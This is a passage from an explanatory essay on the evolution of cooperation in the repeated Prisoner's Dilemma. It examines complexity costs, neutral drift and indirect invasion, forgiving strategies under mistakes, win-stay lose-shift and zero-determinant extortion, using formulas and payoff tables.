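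The result assumes that mistakes are rare and that players hardly discount the future. At w = 0.9, after the pattern breaks, the signalling mutant expects 9 points against an ALT player, while two ALT players expect 10 each. If further mistakes are rare enough to ignore, mutants do better than ALT players only when they make up more than 1/17 of a randomly mixing population, the same share that TFT needs among defectors. This share falls towards zero as w approaches 1, so a few mutants are enough only when players are extremely patient.

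### Strategies that cost something to run

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, reached a similar conclusion. Like Neyman, they treated strategies as machines, but they assumed that when two machines earn the same payoffs, selection favours the one with fewer internal states. Under their modified definition of evolutionary stability, only outcomes that maximise the players' combined payoff can last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperation in almost every round.

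Even a tiny penalty for each state a strategy has undermines GRIM. Two GRIM players never use their punishing state, so ALLC earns the same with one state instead of two. ALLC can then replace GRIM, which leaves the population open to defectors. Two TAT-FOR-TIT players avoid this problem because they use their defecting state in the first round and their cooperating state afterwards. Binmore and Samuelson found that a population of only TAT-FOR-TIT players can be stable.

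But Binmore and Samuelson's conclusion depends on when the cost of a machine's states is counted. Suppose a few TFT players enter a population of ALLD players, and matches never end, so only the average payoff per round matters. TFT's loss in the first round doesn't affect its average, so both strategies average 1 point against ALLD. Binmore and Samuelson next compare how the two strategies do against the newcomers, before counting the cost. TFT averages 3 and ALLD averages 1, so TFT invades. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, counts the cost before making that comparison, as the standard definition of an ESS requires. TFT has two states and ALLD has one, so ALLD wins regardless of how the newcomers do against each other. Volij proved that ALLD is then the only ESS.

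The disagreement is about which of two small quantities is smaller, the gains newcomers make from meeting each other or the payoff penalty for an extra state. Volij's order is right if newcomers are rare enough that the gains are smaller. Binmore and Samuelson's order requires the penalty to be smaller.

Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, gave each state of an automaton a small definite cost instead of using complexity only to break ties. The efficient outcome was then no longer the only one, and a folk theorem held again. Van Veelen and García (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, extended Cooper's result to values of w below 1 and found that ALLD can resist any group of newcomers below a certain size, whatever their strategy.

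Machines can still cooperate in equilibrium when states are costly, but they have to do something unpleasant first. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, studied machines that defect for N rounds as a kind of password and then cooperate. Any later defection sends them back to the beginning. A simpler machine cannot give the password and then cooperate, so nobody can save money by dropping the states that punish. With long-run average payoffs, the highest cost per state that mutual cooperation can survive is

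$$\max_N \frac{N(R-P)-(T-R)}{N(N+1)}.$$

With Axelrod's payoffs, this comes to 1/3 of a point per round for passwords of two or three rounds. A machine with a two-round password has three states, so the deduction is 1 point a round, which leaves it 2 of its 3 points. ALLD averages 7/3 points a round against it and loses 1/3 for its single state, which also leaves 2.

The formula gives zero for TAT-FOR-TIT, the machine with a one-round password. ALLD gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds against it, for an average of 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, any positive cost per state makes ALLD the better choice. Even with longer passwords, no equilibrium with lasting cooperation survives if players can change machines during the match, because once cooperation has begun, a player would switch to ALLC to use fewer states.

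### Starting, thriving and lasting

Axelrod can reply that he set out to show more than that cooperation could be an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* he says his theoretical results concern "initial viability, robustness, and stability". Cooperation has to start among defectors, do well among varied strategies, and then resist invasion. The folk theorem covers only stability, and it applies equally to every stable pattern of play.

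This is a good reply when the alternative is constant defection. If w is high enough, small clusters of TFT players can invade a population of defectors, but no cluster of defectors can invade a population of TFT players. The folk theorem has no such asymmetry. However, GRIM can invade constant defection with the same degree of clustering, and it remains stable down to w = 1/2, which is too low for TFT. TFT's only advantage over GRIM is that it does well among a mix of strategies, and the evidence for that comes from the tournaments, whose results depend on the programs submitted.

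The reply is weaker against other equilibria. At w = 0.9, ALT players can also spread among defectors, even if only about 8.7 percent of their meetings are with each other, compared with 4.8 percent for TFT. Once ALT is established, TFT players can spread only if almost half their meetings are with each other. TFT cooperates in round 2, when ALT's pattern calls for a defection, and the ALT player then defects for the rest of the match. TFT therefore earns 11.1 points against ALT, while ALT players earn 20.5 with each other.

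How serious this is depends on how often strategies like ALT arise. André argues that small mutations are much more common than large ones, so evolution usually takes the simplest available step. A strategy that adjusts its behaviour to the round number needs a more complex mechanism and gains nothing from it unless others already do the same, so a simpler mutant will usually spread first. This would remove many of the strange equilibria in the folk theorem. But André's main model lets a mutant spread only if it scores more against the residents than they score against each other. No strategy can do that against ALLD, so in this model cooperation could never start from constant defection. Axelrod's clusters would allow it to start, provided something brings the first cooperators together.

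## The view that no strategy is stable for good

Axelrod's stability theorem rules out newcomers that would score more against tit for tat (TFT) players than those players score with each other, but not newcomers that score the same. Selection neither favours nor removes these neutral mutants, so their numbers can rise by chance. The resulting mixed population may be open to strategies that TFT players alone would have kept out. Several theorists have concluded that no strategy, cooperative or uncooperative, is stable for good.

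### How unconditional cooperators weaken tit for tat

Axelrod and Hamilton claimed in 1981 that tit for tat (TFT) is evolutionarily stable if w, the probability of another round, is high enough. This is wrong under Maynard Smith and Price's stricter definition, because TFT and unconditional cooperation (ALLC) earn the same score whether they play each other or themselves, 30 points per player when w = 0.9.

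In a finite population, how common ALLC becomes then depends on chance. The probability that a single ALLC mutant's descendants ever number n is roughly 1/n, like the probability that a gambler who starts a fair game with one chip ever holds n chips.

As ALLC spreads, defection becomes more profitable. A rare ALLD player scores 50 points against ALLC and 14 against TFT, which averages more than the residents' 30 once ALLC makes up over 4/9 of the population. In general, ALLD can enter when ALLC's share exceeds

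$$1-\frac{T-R}{w(T-P)}.$$

With Axelrod's payoffs, this rises only to 1/2 as w approaches 1, so longer relationships add very little protection against this kind of decline.

Defectors that invade don't necessarily take over. They do best against ALLC, which becomes rarer as they spread, and TFT may then recover. The table shows what the replicator equation predicts at w = 0.9 when a few ALLD players enter a mixture of TFT and ALLC.

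| ALLC's share when defectors arrive | Defectors' highest share | ALLC's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | they die out at once | 40% |
| 50% | 3% | 39% |
| 67% | 40% | 16% |
| 80% | 79% | 1% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% |

An outbreak of defection ends with TFT more common than before if ALLC players make up less than 8/9 of the population. Above that share, too few TFT players are left to stop the defectors. In a population of 100, if no defectors appear in the meantime, one ALLC mutant has about a 1 in 45 chance of spreading far enough to let defectors invade, and a 1 in 89 chance of spreading far enough to let them take over.

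Defectors that appear often can protect TFT because they reduce ALLC before it becomes too common. In the simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, cooperation usually ended because reciprocators had become too lenient through drift. In large populations, frequent mutation could maintain a variety of strategies that slowed this drift.

ALLC may not need luck to spread among TFT players. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that TFT players have to keep track of the other player's last move, which may take energy. If it does, selection favours ALLC over TFT until defectors arrive.

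Axelrod's ratchet argument doesn't rule out any of this, because it applies only if all the residents use the same nice, stable strategy. A population that has drifted towards ALLC no longer meets that condition, even though everyone in it still cooperates in every round.

### Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem

A neutral mutant can also gain an advantage over TFT if a third strategy is present. Suppose a few players in a TFT population use tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. A few others use *suspicious tit for tat*, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The table gives expected totals at w = 0.9 for the strategy on the left.

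| | against TFT | against tit for two tats | against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious TFT | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

TFT retaliates against the opening defection of suspicious TFT, and the two then take turns defecting. Tit for two tats ignores that defection, so it scores less than its opponent in the first round, but both players cooperate from round 2 onwards. Since tit for two tats scores the same as TFT in all other pairings, it does better overall as long as some players use suspicious TFT.

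Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that a pair of mutants like this can undermine any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. They said that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the condition as

$$w > \min\left(\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{P-S}{R-S}\right),$$

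which is 1/3 with Axelrod's payoffs, an average of only 1.5 rounds.

A strategy must include responses to moves that its own users never make. TFT, for example, has a rule for answering an opening defection, though two TFT players never need it. The argument relies on two mutants. One, the twin, behaves exactly like the residents except in its response to one such move. The other makes that move, then rewards the twin's response and punishes the residents'. Whatever the residents' response is, someone could design a pair of mutants that gives a different response a higher payoff.

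If the residents would respond by cooperating, the twin defects, which already pays more in that round. If the residents would respond by defecting, the twin has to cooperate, and the other mutant has to make this worthwhile later. Suppose the twin gets S in that round and R in every later one, while a resident gets P throughout. The twin comes out ahead if

$$S+\frac{wR}{1-w} > \frac{P}{1-w},$$

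which gives the second fraction in the theorem's condition.

This process can be slow. If mutation keeps suspicious TFT at 1 percent of the population, tit for two tats outscores TFT by only 0.03 points out of 30, and would need roughly 4,000 generations to grow from 1 percent to half of the population. Once tit for two tats makes up about 65 percent of the population, suspicious TFT can spread without mutation, because it scores 32 points against this more forgiving strategy. The two can then coexist, with suspicious TFT at about a tenth of the population. But a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit tit for two tats, as TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament, and scores 40.5 against it.

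The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares the different standards of stability. All of them require that no mutant does better against the residents than the residents do against each other. They differ in what else they require when a mutant does equally well.

| Standard | Further requirement if a mutant ties | Does TFT meet it at w = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
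| Collective stability (Axelrod) | None | Yes |
| Neutral stability | Residents do at least as well against the mutant as it does against itself | Yes |
| Evolutionary stability (Maynard Smith and Price) | Residents do better against the mutant than it does against itself | No |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's standard | Residents do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy | No |

When w is high, no strategy meets either of the last two standards. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein had already shown in 1984 that none is evolutionarily stable. ALLD also fails, because suspicious TFT never cooperates with ALLD or with itself and so earns the same as ALLD. But infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable, and their users may cooperate with one another always, never or some of the time.

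### Random strategies and mistakes

Randomising doesn't solve the problem. Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), and in 1994 Lorberbaum extended it to strategies that randomise. A player in equilibrium randomises between cooperating and defecting only if both are equally good, so a mutant that always chooses one of the two ties with the residents.

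Mistakes make more of a difference. If players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, every sequence of moves occurs occasionally, so a mutant that responds differently from the residents is no longer sure to tie with them. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

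TFT fails this test, as it fails subgame perfection, because in a long relationship letting a single defection pass yields a higher payoff than retaliating. ALLC therefore has an advantage over TFT when there are mistakes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) finds that, in this case, it takes at least two TFT players to invade a population of defectors, but a single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, and a single ALLD player has one among ALLC players.

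Leimar and McNamara (2023), however, report in *Game theory in biology* that models with mistakes have many fairly simple evolutionarily stable strategies. Two well-known ones are contrite tit for tat, which accepts retaliation for its own mistakes, and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, WSLS is evolutionarily stable if both players move at the same time, mistakes are rare, and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. When players take turns, no cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round is evolutionarily stable.

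So the claim that no strategy can be evolutionarily stable depends on players never making mistakes. But mistakes can make defection stable as well as cooperation. ALLD also passes Boyd's test, because defecting is the only best response to it, whatever has happened before. The protection against mutants can also be weak. If a mistake leads to some situation once in a thousand rounds, a mutant that handles it badly loses points only that often, and in a small population luck can easily outweigh such a small disadvantage.

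### Indirect invasion

*Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012), by Matthijs van Veelen, distinguishes harmless neutral mutants from those that make a collapse possible. In an *indirect invasion*, one or more neutral mutants spread by chance until another strategy, which could not have invaded the original population, has an advantage. For example, ALLC can spread by chance in a TFT population until ALLD can invade.

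Julián García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that such a path leads out of every equilibrium if the continuation probability is high enough. The result covers single strategies and finite mixtures, however complex the strategies are, so it would apply to cleverer players too.

Any strategy that cooperates with itself is vulnerable to a mutant that makes the same moves as the residents but responds to an unexpected defection as if the other player had made the expected move. The mutant earns the same payoff as the residents because they never defect unexpectedly against it. If it becomes common enough, ALLD can exploit it without being punished. Van Veelen and García use a mutant of this kind in their work on strategies that carry a payoff penalty for being run.

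The same process can displace defection. Suspicious TFT can spread by chance among ALLD players, since everyone defects and scores 10 points at w = 0.9. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, add a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other's last move. This player earns 8.1 points against ALLD and 27 against suspicious TFT, so it has an advantage once suspicious TFT exceeds about 10 percent of the population. For ordinary TFT, the threshold is only 7 percent. In either case, defectors then decline until they disappear. These thresholds are much lower than the 8/9 share that ALLC must reach for ALLD to replace TFT, so at this w defection is easier to displace than TFT.

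The same reasoning applies to matches of known length, where Lindgren and Verendel's Followers make it possible for Convincers to spread. Cooperation can also start this way without Axelrod's clusters, although suspicious TFT first has to appear and then spread by luck.

García and van Veelen tested how often this happens in simulations. Each strategy was a machine with any number of internal states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in a state, or change which state came next. Every population started with ALLD. Players met in random pairs, and after each round the match continued with probability 0.75, for an average of four rounds. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and higher-scoring players left more offspring.

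For each common strategy, a program calculated the highest payoff any opponent could get against it. If its users already earned that much with each other, the strategy was a Nash equilibrium. Large populations spent almost all their time at such equilibria but kept moving from one to another, with cooperation rising and falling. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of these transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000.

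The high percentages are unsurprising. By definition, no mutant can do better than the residents at a Nash equilibrium, and mutants that do worse rarely spread in a large population, so those that spread are mostly neutral, meaning they do as well as the residents. The simulations also show that simple mutations produce the right neutral mutants, in the right order, often enough for populations to keep changing. García and van Veelen conclude that the way new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

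Complexity costs, which reduce a player's payoff for each internal state its strategy uses, make the two directions less equal because they penalise suspicious TFT among ALLD players and favour ALLC among TFT players. Van Veelen and García found that with these costs every cooperative equilibrium remains open to indirect invasion, while ALLD can resist any small enough group of newcomers. In their simulations, average cooperation still ranged from zero to its level without complexity costs, depending on the size of the costs and the population. When the costs are tiny, suspicious TFT is almost neutral and can still spread by chance.

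### How large a share a strategy needs

No strategy can resist every sequence of mutants, but some are harder to dislodge than others, and the best defence of Axelrod rests on this difference. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) compare strategies by their *minimal stabilising frequency*, the smallest share of the population at which a strategy can withstand any invasion. They prove that nice and retaliatory strategies need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and pure defection needs the largest. They call part of Axelrod's evolutionary story false but think his main intuition was right in this specific sense.

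The reasoning is simplest when w is close to 1, so that only average payoffs per round matter. Suppose residents make up a share p of the population and earn V per round with each other. The most dangerous mutants cooperate among themselves and defect against residents. Residents then average at most pV + (1 − p)P, and the mutants average at least pP + (1 − p)R. The residents can hold their ground only if

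$$p \ge \frac{R-P}{(R-P)+(V-P)}.$$

For a strategy that always cooperates with itself, V = 3 and the minimum is 1/2. For Maskin's ALT players, who cooperate every other round, the minimum is 2/3. For ALLD, V = 1 and the minimum is the whole population.

TFT reaches the minimum of 1/2 because it never finishes more than 5 points behind its opponent. In a long match, mutants that lower a TFT player's average lower their own by almost as much, so the larger group gains more from cooperation among its own members. Being nice isn't enough to reach the minimum, since ALLC also has V = 3 but defectors exploit it.

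When matches are shorter, those few points matter more. Over two rounds at w = 0.9, a mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating against TFT earns 0.7 points less than it would by cooperating, while the TFT player earns 1.2 less. Even if such mutants cooperate perfectly with each other, TFT is safe from them if its share of the population, p, is large enough that 0.7p is at least 1.2(1 − p), which means p is at least 12/19. No other way of playing against TFT requires a larger share. The table compares this share with the share below which randomly mixing TFT players could displace ALLD.

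| w | Share at which TFT is safe | Share that ALLD needs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| 0.9 | 63.2% | 94.1% |
| 0.99654 | 50.4% | 99.8% |

TFT's advantage in robustness therefore depends on long relationships. At w = 2/3, it is still collectively stable but has no margin at all.

Bendor and Swistak's result also depends on how strategies spread. They use a standard dynamic in which a strategy's share of the population changes according to how its payoff compares with the average. Suppose 1 percent of a TFT population switches to tit for two tats and another 1 percent to suspicious TFT. Tit for two tats scores slightly more than TFT, but suspicious TFT scores much less, so the mutants as a group do worse than TFT and TFT's share rises. If everyone instead copied the most successful strategy, the whole population would switch to tit for two tats at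 once.

The two sides' theorems are compatible because they deal with different threats. A minimal stabilising frequency is the share of the population a strategy needs to resist invasion when only selection is at work. Chance or repeated mutation can still push the strategy below that level. At w = 0.9, ALLC can drift up to almost 37 percent of a TFT population without letting any other strategy invade, but beyond that share TFT's stability is no longer guaranteed.

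### What "stable" can still mean

Axelrod's theorem is still correct as he stated it. When relationships are long, TFT can also survive large invasions by mixed groups of mutants, and ALLD cannot survive comparable ones. This supports his view that reciprocity has an advantage over constant defection.

Cooperation is not necessarily permanent once it is established. It is protected only while enough players would still retaliate against defection, and when no one defects, selection doesn't favor players who would retaliate over those who wouldn't. Stability in Axelrod's account is better understood as resistance to invasion that can last a long time, particularly in large populations, where a neutral mutant is much less likely to become common by chance. How long it lasts depends on how often mistakes occur and which new strategies appear, and Axelrod's theorem leaves both out.

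## Mistakes, forgiveness and extortion

Players in Axelrod's theorems always make the move their strategy calls for. Real players sometimes defect by accident or mistake a partner for someone else. Tit for tat (TFT) performs badly when such errors occur, and many theorists concluded that players who make mistakes need a more forgiving kind of reciprocity. Researchers later found equally simple strategies that can force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation.

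### How one slip starts a feud

Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and the first defects by accident in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| Second player | C | C | D | C | D |

When two players each copy the other's last move, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting, and they average 2.5 points a round until one of them makes another mistake. Mutual cooperation resumes if the player due to defect cooperates by accident. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both defect until a third mistake starts the alternation again.

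Slips end mutual cooperation and mutual defection at the same rate, and both lead to alternation. From there, the next slip is equally likely to lead to either. In the long run, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two states:

$$\tfrac14(3)+\tfrac12(2.5)+\tfrac14(1)=2.25.$$

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose at random every round get the same average payoff. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but do not change the final average.

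The random ending limits the damage, because many matches stop before a feud has gone on for long. If each move goes wrong with probability e, the expected payoff in round n is

$$2.25+(1-2e)^n-\tfrac14(1-2e)^{2n}.$$

The table weights these payoffs by the chance that each round takes place, with one move in 100 going wrong.

| w | Mean number of rounds | Average per round for two TFT players |
|---|---|---|
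| 0.9 | 10 | 2.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.53 |
| 0.99654 | 289 | 2.38 |
| close to 1 | very large | 2.25 |

Both the case against tit for tat and Axelrod's case for reciprocity are strongest in long relationships. In a match of about ten rounds, tit-for-tat players lose only 3 percent of their points to occasional mistakes.

### Forgiving one defection in three

*Generous tit for tat* (GTFT) always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability q after the other player defects. If q is 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average before one player forgives. If one move in 100 goes wrong, two GTFT players average 2.97 points a round in a very long match.

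Too much forgiveness would make defection profitable. The Swedish researcher Per Molander worked out the best level in 1985, and Szabó and Fáth give it, for long matches with rare mistakes, as

$$q = \min\left(1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right).$$

The two terms correspond to the same challengers as in Axelrod's theorem about TFT. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R. In the next round, GTFT retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the player then loses R − S. With Axelrod's payoffs, the expected loss of 3(1 − q) offsets the gain of 2 only if q is at most 1/3. A player who always defects averages P + q(T − P), or 1 + 4q, which is at most 3 if q is at most 1/2. The lower of the two limits, 1/3, applies.

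A random ending leaves less room for forgiveness, because the retaliation may never come. The first term becomes

$$1-\frac{T-R}{w(R-S)}.$$

The highest safe q is then 0.26 at w = 0.9, 1/6 at w = 0.8 and zero at w = 2/3. Forgiveness is safer and more useful in longer relationships. It also has to be unpredictable, because an opponent who knew which defection GTFT would forgive could defect at that point.

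Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested whether selection would produce this level of generosity. In their 1992 simulation, 100 strategies competed over many generations, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after it defected. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, their first runs favoured generous strategies only because a faulty random number generator produced TFT too often. After Nowak corrected it, constant defection (ALLD) took over every time. Cooperation returned when they added TFT to the starting population, even at a share of 1 percent.

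In the runs that included TFT, ALLD dominated for about 100 generations, until it had almost eliminated the players it exploited. TFT then spread, because its few remaining users could cooperate with one another. By about generation 300, GTFT had replaced it. Sigmund compared TFT to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

Szabó and Fáth repeated the experiment with 225 evenly spaced strategies. After ALLD and TFT, the most common strategies were those that forgave 8, 15, 22, 29 and finally 36 percent of defections, close to Molander's limit. Their payoff formula shows why the first of these steps is easy. A player who forgives 8 percent of defections averages 2.77 points against a strict TFT player, while two strict players average 2.25 with each other. (In this simulation even the strictest strategies made the unintended move 1 percent of the time.)

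The simulation supports Axelrod's view that strict reciprocity can get cooperation started, but not his choice of TFT as the strategy to keep using. Like his ecological simulation, it is limited because no new strategies could enter, and the result depended on whether TFT was there at the start.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

With q = 1/3 and one move in 100 going wrong, an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) averages 2.97 points against GTFT players, the same as GTFT players average against each other. ALLC can therefore still spread by chance in a GTFT population and allow defectors to invade.

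Nowak and Sigmund proposed a strategy without this weakness in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which they called Pavlov, repeats its move after T or R and switches otherwise. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

Two WSLS players repair a slip in two rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
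|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | D (slip) | D | C |
| Second player | C | C | D | C |
| Points | 3 and 3 | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

The first player gets 5 points from the mistaken defection and defects again, while the second gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch to cooperation.

Against ALLC, the same rule leads WSLS to exploit its partner. After a slip by either player, WSLS defects, earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another slip. If slips are rare, it spends about half of a long match defecting and averages about 4 points a round, while ALLC averages 1.5. ALLC players do much worse than the WSLS players around them, so they cannot accumulate by chance as they can among TFT or GTFT players.

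The weakness of WSLS is that it tries to cooperate again after every round of mutual defection. ALLD can take advantage of this in every other round, earning T, P, T, P and so on. WSLS keeps ALLD out only if

$$\frac{T+wP}{1-w^2} \le \frac{R}{1-w}, \quad\text{or}\quad w \ge \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With Axelrod's payoffs the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so any chance of the match ending gives ALLD an advantage. At w = 0.9, ALLD has an expected score of 31.05 points against WSLS, while two WSLS players have an expected score of 30 each.

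If the temptation T is 4 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 1/2. At w = 0.9, ALLD then expects 25.8 points against WSLS, less than the 30 that WSLS expects against itself. In the donation game the threshold is c/(b − c), so WSLS can work only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c. When w is above the threshold, following WSLS is also the best reply to a WSLS player after every history. With Axelrod's payoffs, TFT does not have this property at any w.

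The table compares the strategies in very long matches with Axelrod's payoffs, when one move in 100 goes wrong for every player.

| Strategy | Average against itself | ALLD's average against it |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2.99 | 4.94 |
| TFT | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.36 |
| WSLS | 2.95 | 2.99 |

With these payoffs, only GTFT of the four strategies both sustains cooperation and leaves ALLD clearly worse off than the residents. The best strategy therefore depends on the payoffs and on whether defectors or unconditional cooperators are the greater threat. In a tournament with mistakes, the ranking also depends on the other entrants.

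### Fixing the terms of exchange

TFT, GTFT and WSLS are *memory-one* strategies. Apart from the first move, each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first. In this notation, TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0), GTFT is (1, q, 1, q) and WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1).

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some memory-one strategies let a player force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies *zero-determinant* because each one makes a determinant in the proof equal to zero.

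Suppose player X wants to gain three times as much as player Y, counting only points above the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. The table shows each player's gain above 1 point and the probability that X will change its move in the next round.

| Outcome, X's move first | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain minus 3 times Y's | Chance that X changes its move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 4/26 |
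| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These switching probabilities are proportional to the numbers in the fourth column, ignoring the signs, and give the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Over a long match, X must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one switch. The negative numbers come from rounds in which X cooperated and the positive one from rounds in which X defected, so they must cancel out on average. X's average gain is therefore exactly three times Y's. This way of proving the result comes from the mathematician Ethan Akin and is simpler than the original.

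The argument assumes nothing about Y's strategy, so a longer memory cannot help Y escape the relation. If Y always cooperates, mutual cooperation occurs in 7/11 of the rounds and X exploits Y in the other 4/11. X then averages 3.73 points per round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and Y averages 1.91. Y cannot do better than this, and would get only 1 point per round by always defecting.

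Press and Dyson called this *extortion*, and the number 3 in the example is the extortion factor. In their numerical experiments with a factor of 5, Y repeatedly made small changes that raised its score. Every run they tried ended with the highest scores possible under that factor, 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. With a factor of 1, the same formula can produce TFT, which forces equal scores.

Another zero-determinant strategy, the *equaliser*, fixes the other player's score at any chosen level from P to R. For example, a player using (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) holds the opponent to an average of exactly 2 points a round. But players cannot fix their own score in this way.

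An opponent who understands the extortion may refuse to cooperate, even though this hurts both players, in the hope that X will lower the factor. Press and Dyson compare this to an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if X might change strategy, because otherwise Y just loses points.

### Extortion when the match may end

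The original result assumes endless matches. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, extended it to matches with a continuation probability w. They found that equalisers exist when

$$w \ge \max\left(\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{P-S}{R-S}\right),$$

which is 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs. Extortionate strategies require w to be strictly above this value, and the extortion factor must be at least

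$$\max\left(\frac{3-w}{4w-2},\ \frac{4-2w}{3w-1}\right).$$

| w | Smallest possible extortion factor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none possible |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 |
| 0.99654 | 1.009 |

As matches get shorter, mild extortion becomes impossible before severe extortion does. An extortioner must open with defection, so it starts far ahead if the other player opens with cooperation. It must then offset this lead in later rounds to bring the expected scores back to the chosen ratio. With a factor of 1.1, its gain minus 1.1 times the other player's is 5.1 after the first round, and each round of mutual cooperation reduces this difference by only 0.2. At w = 0.9, a match lasts nine more rounds on average, which is too few to offset the lead. With a factor of 3, the difference starts at 7, but each round of mutual cooperation reduces it by 4.

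The factor of 3 therefore remains possible at w = 0.9 if X adjusts its probabilities for the chance of the match ending. Against ALLC, X averages 37.3 points in total and ALLC 19.1. But the factor holds only on average. A tenth of these matches end after one round, with X ahead by 5 points to 0.

*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) found that, as players misread each other's moves more often, zero-determinant strategies require a higher w and can enforce fewer relations between the scores.

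### From extortion to generosity

Extortion works badly when both players try it. If each insists on gaining three times as much above 1 point a round as the other, both gains must be zero, so both average 1 point. An extortioner also averages only 1 point a round against TFT in a long match, because TFT forces equal scores.

This matters much more in a population than in a single match, because a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself. *The Art of War* describes earlier work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, who showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution. These strategies can do well if players recognise their opponents and adjust, for example by cooperating with their own kind.

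Extortioners can still help cooperation get started, as Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). They never cooperate first, so among ALLD players they earn the same as everyone else and can spread by chance. Once extortioners are common, even ALLC does better than they do, because it averages 1.91 points against an extortioner with a factor of 3, while two extortioners average 1 against each other.

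A player using a *generous* zero-determinant strategy loses a fixed multiple of what the opponent loses, compared with mutual cooperation, and the multiple is greater than 1. For example, the average score of a player using (1, 0.4, 0.65, 0.1) falls short of 3 points by 1.5 times as much as the opponent's. Against ALLD in a long match, this player averages 0.86 points and ALLD averages 1.57. But two generous players who open with cooperation average 3, so an ALLD player who enters a population of generous players still scores much less than they do.

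Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how generous a strategy can safely be. They called a resident strategy *robust* if selection never makes a single mutant more likely to take over than a neutral one. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and the population is large, a mutant M has this advantage over a resident strategy G if

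$$V(M|M)+2V(M|G) > V(G|M)+2V(G|G),$$

where V now stands for the average payoff per round. Suppose that M loses 1 point compared with mutual cooperation when it meets G, and G loses k points. Mutants can average at most R with each other, so the left side is at most 3R − 2 and the right side is 3R − k. The mutant can have an advantage only if k is greater than 2. A generous player can therefore safely lose up to twice as much as the opponent.

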